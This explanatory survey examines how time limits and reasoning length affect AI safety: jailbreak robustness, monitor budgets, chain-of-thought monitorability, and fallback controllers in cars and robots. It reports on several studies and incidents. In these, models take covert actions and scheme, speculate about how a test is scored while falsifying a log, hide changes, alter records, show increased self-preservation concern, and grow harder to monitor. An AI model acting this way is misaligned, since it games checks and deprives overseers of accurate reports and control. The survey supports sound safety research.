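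Carlsmith suggests that developers could deliberately put models under time pressure in training, but warns that this could make them less competitive. A deadline in deployment would instead give a scheming system less time to check for traps, but the system might have already made its plans. In a two-speed system, the slow component would still have plenty of time to plan.

### Teaching models to reason about rules

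Experiments with current models can't settle whether time pressure prevents scheming, but they do test whether reasoning makes models behave better. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training models to think about written safety rules before they answer. It blames some failures of earlier models on their having to "respond instantly". The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
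2. The model receives safety rules along with a request and writes out its reasoning and answer. OpenAI keeps good examples and removes the rules from the prompts.
3. The model trains on these examples, so it learns both the rules and how to apply them.
4. It practises further, and a second model that can read the rules scores its answers.

OpenAI compared its o1 model, which it trained this way, with GPT-4o and two models from other companies. o1 was better at refusing harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as in how long it thinks, so this comparison can't show how much the thinking time contributed.

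A later study used the same method against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, according to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Both the original and the retrained o3 could reason, so this drop measures the effect of the training. Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the study, found no evidence that the models were actively pursuing long-term goals of their own. Most of their covert behaviour was a reaction to a particular situation, which falls well short of scheming in Carlsmith's sense.

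*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* also reports that training a model to reason about guidelines helped it resist unfamiliar kinds of attack. But a model trained to follow a rule may still fail to apply it to something it has inferred. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Neither gave an unsafe response when a harmful request was stated outright in a long text. When they had to piece the request together from scattered fragments, 18% of one model's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. An agent that collects information over many steps could easily encounter a harmful request in this scattered form.

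### More time to resist an attack

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that time itself helps, because the researchers varied how long the same models reasoned. Attackers tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini give wrong answers to sums, obey instructions planted in web pages, or break rules. The researchers didn't train the models against these attacks. When the rules were clear, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

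Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They found 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tested each prompt on the other four.

| Reasoning level | Share of prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
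| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The number of attempts doubled from the lowest level to the highest, and the share of borrowed prompts that worked fell by almost half. But levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts, and nearly a fifth of the borrowed prompts still worked at the highest level.

More reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. Some information has both harmless and harmful uses, and a model can think about a request for it at length and still give an answer that a grader counts as harmful. In some of the arithmetic tests, a little more reasoning initially made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed it to work out what the attacker wanted. Attackers can also try to make a model think less, although developers can watch for unusually short reasoning.

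Zaremba and colleagues explain the limits of their result by listing what a safe response requires. Developers have to write adequate rules. The model has to learn those rules, tell its instructions apart from other text, and apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. Extra thinking time helps only with applying the rules.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, so more thinking time is a poor substitute for safety training.

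These results matter for products with short latency budgets because their developers often choose low reasoning levels. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, uses the second lowest of its five levels by default. Its levels may not match those in the table, but a safety test at a high reasoning level wouldn't show how the model behaves in an ordinary call.

### When longer reasoning leads a model astray

Longer reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would have got right immediately. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, but inserted irrelevant statements about probability before the question. With little or no reasoning, all the models answered almost every question correctly. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%,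 or to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. The models often considered the simple answer but then went back to the irrelevant details.

In one version of the test, the researchers asked for more or less reasoning. In the other, they collected five answers to the same question and compared the short ones with the long ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. A long answer may therefore be a sign that the model is already confused rather than the cause of its mistake. On the logic puzzles, asking for more reasoning improved several models' accuracy, but answers that were longer without such a request tended to be less accurate.

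Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find cases where reasoning hurts. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. On a grade-prediction task, extended reasoning led models to rely on plausible but misleading details, and a few worked examples largely corrected this.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer about safety questions. Other models showed different patterns. A model's answers to such questions are weak evidence of how it would act as an agent, but the finding is a reason to test behaviour at several reasoning lengths.

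An agent can also waste a larger budget. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, a 2026 study of agents built on small open models, an agent using Phi-4-reasoning reached its token limit on 164 of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and solved 12% of those. With a real deadline, it would nearly always have run out of time.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A system that always makes the same mistake poses a different risk from one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by dividing errors into two parts:

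error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose three robots try to stop at a charging point, each with an average squared error of 100.

| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 cm to the left | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cm or 14 cm to the left, equally often | 64 | 36 | 0.36 |
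| 10 cm to the left or right, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The robot that always stops to the left behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while the one that stops on either side behaves more like a machine that causes accidents.

Hägele and colleagues tested several reasoning models on science questions, safety questions and programming tasks, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. The same was true of programming attempts with more actions than usual.

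Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. As in Gema and colleagues' tests, an attempt that runs long without a larger budget may do so because something has gone wrong. The results therefore don't show that giving a model more time makes it erratic.

Averaging several independent attempts also makes errors more consistent. With four attempts, the variance of the robot in the middle row would fall from 36 to 9, while its squared bias would stay at 64. A model can average its answers to a science question, but Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the real world are often irreversible. For example, a robot can't undo a collision with a wall by averaging that attempt with better ones.

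They conclude that advanced AI systems may be more likely to cause accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. But their tasks had well-defined goals, and they expect bias to matter more when developers train a system on a poorly chosen goal. Incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise even when both kinds of error fall, if bias falls faster.

### Misbehaviour on difficult tasks

Some models look for ways to satisfy a test without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI published a model's reasoning about a test that involved falsifying a log. The model speculated about how it would be scored, including whether the scoring looked for certain keywords. Carlsmith expects scheming to require this kind of extra thinking, although a model can do it without any plan to gain power.

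Anthropic has reported that one of its models was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions sometimes hid what they had done. It also found that some agents in simulated workplaces altered records and concealed changes to code. These reports show that reasoning models can misbehave, but they don't compare the same model with more and less time to think.

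Models can also misbehave without thinking the situation through. *AM-Bench* (2026) graded how fully models reasoned about the dilemmas it gave them. In five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, misaligned responses came with partial reasoning more often than with full reasoning. This could be because more thought prevents some bad decisions, or because the models reason only partially most of the time.

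*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested whether reasoning effort changes how much an instruction to pursue profit distorts models' decisions, for example by making them more permissive or less willing to escalate a problem. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the effect was about 20 percentage points at low and default effort but only 3 points at high effort. Three models that had resisted the instruction in earlier tests still resisted it at every effort level. The experiment had only ten trials in each condition, so it is early evidence that reasoning can protect a susceptible model.

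Extra time can make an agent less safe if the agent uses it to take more actions. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others. An agent that takes 100 actions then has a 9.5% chance of causing harm at least once. If more careful thinking halved the risk of each action but the agent took 1,000 actions, that chance would rise to 39%. To test whether thinking time reduces harm, a developer therefore has to hold the number of actions constant, or at least report it.

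### When waiting has a cost

The questions, web pages and programming tasks in these experiments generally stay the same while a model reasons. Waiting is also a safe default when a model is deciding whether to obey a harmful request, because it does no harm during the minute it takes to recognise the problem. A moving car that takes a minute to recognise a hazard will usually have passed or hit it by then.

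Delay can cancel the benefit of better reasoning. Suppose an agent chooses safely 80% of the time after half a second of thought and 90% after one second. Suppose also that the situation may change every 50 ms, and that any change makes the chosen action unsafe.

| Chance of a change every 50 ms | Safe actions after 0.5 seconds | Safe actions after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (paused) | 80% | 90% |
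| 1% | 72% | 74% |
| 2% | 65% | 60% |

In the paused test, the extra half-second halves the number of unsafe actions. If there is a 1% chance that the situation will change, the extra time makes hardly any difference, and at 2% it makes the agent less safe. Delay does less harm in real situations, because many changes don't affect which action is best, but an experiment that pauses can't show at what point extra thinking time starts to make the agent less safe.

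Whether more thinking time makes an agent safer also depends on what the agent does by default while it thinks. A voice assistant that keeps a caller waiting changes no records, and a robot arm can often stop safely unless it is holding something that will spill. A second of thought is far more dangerous in a car that keeps going at full speed, as Uber's self-driving car did in Tempe.

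## How do time limits affect oversight?

A short deadline leaves less time for an agent to write reasoning that people can inspect, less time for an automatic check before it acts, and often no time for a person to step in. A simple, fast controller with the power to stop the agent can prevent some of the resulting harm, but it can't replace the missing reasoning. Even when an agent does write out its reasoning, the text isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted.

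### Acting without waiting for the explanation

*TacitVLA* (Lu, You et al., 2026) describes a robot and driving model in which one part interprets camera images and can generate reasoning text, and another part produces the movements. In most reasoning models of this type, the action part uses both the processed scene and the finished text. In TacitVLA, the action part never uses reasoning text from the same computation, so it doesn't have to wait for that text.

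The model still learns to write reasoning during training, which changes the scene representations that the action part uses. The researchers compared TacitVLA with a version that waits for its own text and one trained without reasoning.

| Simulated test | Score, no reasoning | Score, waits for text | Score, TacitVLA | Delay, waits for text (ms) | Delay, TacitVLA (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
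| Robot arm in altered scenes | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 497 | 147 |
| Robot arm, counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 220 | 127 |
| Driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 | 127 |

TacitVLA was up to 3.4 times as fast as the version that waits, with similar scores. In driving, the version that waits caused collisions in 5.5% of scenes and TacitVLA in 6.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulated car replanned every 100 ms, but both versions took longer than that to compute, so the simulator apparently paused for them. The driving scores therefore don't reflect any benefit from TacitVLA's speed.

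In the counting tasks, the robot has to remember what it has already done, such as how many objects it has moved. TacitVLA writes a short note about each stage while the robot is moving, and later actions depend on these notes. The delay before an action is

delay = action computation + any writing time that exceeds the movement time

Here the action takes 127 ms to compute, the note takes 93 ms to write and the movement lasts 800 ms, so writing the note during the movement adds no delay. If the note took 900 ms, the next action would be 100 ms late.

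### What the text can tell an investigator

Suppose a car running TacitVLA brakes suddenly and the car behind hits it. TacitVLA writes no text when it drives, although Lu and colleagues point out that it could write some for people to inspect after choosing an action. If that text mentioned slowing down for a cyclist, an investigator would have some evidence that the model had detected a cyclist, because the text and the action come from the same processed images. But the text couldn't establish that the car braked because of the cyclist, since the part of the model that chose the action didn't receive the text and might have responded to a shadow.

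The notes in the counting tasks are more informative because they affect what the robot does later. If the robot presses a button four times instead of three, a missing note could explain the mistake.

If an investigator suspects that a self-driving vehicle braked because of a cyclist, they can test this by removing the cyclist from the recorded images and running the model again. If the model still brakes, something else was probably responsible. This test works even if the model wrote nothing about its decision, but the developer must have kept the images and the exact version of the model.

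Even when a driving model finishes its reasoning before planning a path, the reasoning may not affect the path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models, including Alpamayo 1.5, reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they had camera images or a record of the car's recent movement. However, *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites another benchmark in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did influence its actions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the connection between reasoning and action varied among four driving models and was often weaker than it appeared from their text. When the researchers removed an object from an image, a model might revise its reasoning but plan a path that didn't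 match.

Yu and colleagues examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand. Fifty were unreliable, usually because they were based on something the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Explanations of lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 40 of 52 for following another car. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the path that came with them. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

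A mismatch between a car's written reasoning and its planned path is a useful warning, even if the reasoning didn't cause the path. An automated check for these mismatches caught most of the unsafe ones but also raised many false alarms. A car that writes nothing can't provide this warning. A planner such as LAD, which can skip its reasoning when time is short, may leave no explanation for its most urgent decisions.

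Developers can train a model's text and actions to agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that a model earns when its own reasoning makes it more confident in its chosen path than reasoning for a different manoeuvre would. The reward doesn't depend on whether the path is good, so a model could earn it by giving a consistent explanation of a bad decision.

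### Does shorter reasoning reveal less?

Language models can often reason more briefly and still reveal what influenced them. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to use fewer tokens, applying three training methods to each. They tested one method at three token budgets, for 15 cases in all, and measured two properties of the reasoning.

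Faithfulness, in their tests, is how much the reasoning helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions:

faithfulness = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, faithfulness is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. Monitorability is whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something, such as the user's opinion, changed the answer.

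Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. One model originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose, while its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor. Even a long explanation could not have made those answers easy to predict. Another model's reasoning became 65% shorter and slightly more faithful.

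Training that shortened the reasoning mostly preserved monitorability, probably because a model needs only one sentence to mention that it took the user's opinion into account. Monitorability declined in some cases where the reasoning had been shortened very heavily. The decline depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its length in tokens, so a developer can't guarantee monitorability by setting a minimum length.

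*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* also found no significant link between changes in monitorability and changes in reasoning length. But reasoning length stayed about the same in most of its tasks, so this was a weak test of very short deadlines.

Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to compress its reasoning.

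### Fitting a check into the budget

A core approach to oversight, according to Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is to use monitors that block harmful actions before an agent carries them out. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. Monitoring uses part of the latency budget, which leaves the agent less time to plan.

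Suppose a robot has 60 ms left after sensing and actuation, as in the earlier example. A program that compares the planned speed with a limit might take 1 ms, leaving 59 ms for planning. A small network that takes 20 ms would leave 40 ms, so a planner that generates 100 tokens per second could produce four tokens instead of six. A language model that takes 500 ms to check a plan wouldn't fit, but it would use only a tenth of the time available to a voice assistant with five seconds to make a booking.

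A designer also has to decide what happens if the check is late. If the agent goes ahead by default, some actions will go unchecked when the computer is busy. If it waits, a slow check can stop a robot mid-movement. A robot can avoid some of this delay by checking its next action chunk while it carries out the current one, but conditions may change after the check.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents that act often. A check that runs ten times per second and wrongly flags 1% of safe actions would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

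### Checking first or reviewing later

A review after the action can take longer and consider more evidence, but it reduces the harm only if someone can still undo the action. Suppose a fast check before the action catches 60% of harmful actions, and a slower review afterward catches 95%, including all those the fast check would catch. If every harmful action does the same amount of damage, the two methods prevent or undo the following shares of the damage.

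| Share of the harm people can undo | Fast check only | Later review only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in a collision | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Half | 60% | 47.5% | 77.5% |
| All, as with a changed record that has a backup | 60% | 95% | 95% |

In this example, the later review alone does better than the fast check alone only if people can undo more than 63% of the harm. Using both is never worse than using either alone, apart from the cost of running them and the delay from the fast check.

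An agent can also handle reversible and irreversible actions differently. An office assistant could move a file immediately but wait for a slow check before deleting it permanently. This is harder for a robot or car, because many of its actions are irreversible and it has to choose them quickly.

### A simple controller that can overrule the planner

A safety controller doesn't have to understand the planner's reasoning if it can tell when stopping is about to become impossible. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

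- A complex controller does the task well, but nobody can prove that it is safe.
- A simple controller does less, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe under stated conditions.
- A switch gives control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

Suppose an AI planner is driving a car towards a stationary lorry, and the simple controller can only brake. The switch checks the distance every t seconds. The planner may keep control if

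distance > v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b)

where v is the car's speed, a is its greatest acceleration and b is how hard it can brake. This is the RSS formula with the car in front standing still and the time between checks as the response time.

At 15 metres per second, with maximum acceleration a at 2 and braking b at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 24.6 metres to stop if the switch checks every 100 ms and 44.9 metres if it checks once per second. Neither figure depends on how long the planner takes, so the planner can reason for several seconds while the switch protects the car. The switch only has to check whether the car could still stop if the planner failed to detect the lorry, not predict whether the planner will detect it. Iqbal's simulated robot similarly braked at a deadline whether or not its language model had answered.

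Uber's test car in Tempe didn't respond until it had recognised an emergency, which was too late. A Simplex switch, which transfers control from the planner to a simpler controller, has to act earlier, while the simpler controller can still prevent a crash. Switching earlier makes the car more cautious, so it may brake even when the planner had a safe way around a lorry.

The proof also depends on its assumptions. If the road is icy, the car may brake less hard than b. If the planner and the switch use the same faulty sensor, neither may detect the lorry. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when a walking robot is halfway through a step. A simple rule covers only harms that engineers can express in quantities such as distance and speed. It can stop a robot's arm from hitting a nurse but won't detect that the robot is holding the wrong medicine.

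### How long a driver needs

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking control from automated systems and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time if the situation was urgent.

An average response time is a poor guide to setting a hard deadline, because some people respond much more slowly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from automated driving when there was no emergency. The typical time was about 4.5 seconds for those who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. Drivers may also need longer to drive well than to take the wheel. In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize.

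UN Regulation 157, which sets rules for automated lane keeping, gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car can begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop. The car may begin sooner after a severe fault. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

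When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself, not the driver, to carry out an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking. The ten seconds are for situations the car can manage in the meantime, such as approaching the end of a motorway. In Tempe, by contrast, the operator received an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

A software agent that acts once per second takes 28,800 actions in an eight-hour day. A person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each action can check 960 of them in that time, or about 3%. Either automatic checks have to select the important cases for the person to review, or the agent has to stop and wait for the reviewer.

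### Extra time for the agent or for its overseers

If a designer can extend a deadline, for example by making a car drive more slowly, the extra time can go to the agent's reasoning, to a check or to a person. Letting the agent write more gives overseers more to read. OpenAI found earlier in 2026 that models had less control over their written reasoning when they reasoned longer, which should make longer reasoning more useful for monitoring.

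But a model that can solve a problem without writing may not need the text it produces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models reason better without writing if their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that text prediction is linked to reasoning without writing, and urges all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

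The November study also found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over their written reasoning, whereas the earlier study found that this control fell with further training. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

AISI's tests also show that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did in mathematics, and that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning as a way to monitor them. Given an extra minute, such a model may write a page of text that it doesn't need to reach its answer.

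Text that an agent writes is more likely to be informative when the agent depends on it later, as with TacitVLA's counting notes or the written plans an agent consults during a task lasting several hours. A longer deadline gives the agent time to write such notes, but only some tasks require them.

Extra time can help automated checks and human overseers even if the agent's text is misleading, because they can examine the planned action itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes actions and outputs among the things a monitor can examine. A program can test whether a planned path would hit someone without any information about why the model chose it. Some harms aren't visible in a single action, such as a series of small payments that together amount to theft. To catch these, overseers need either reasoning they can trust or enough time to look at the whole series.
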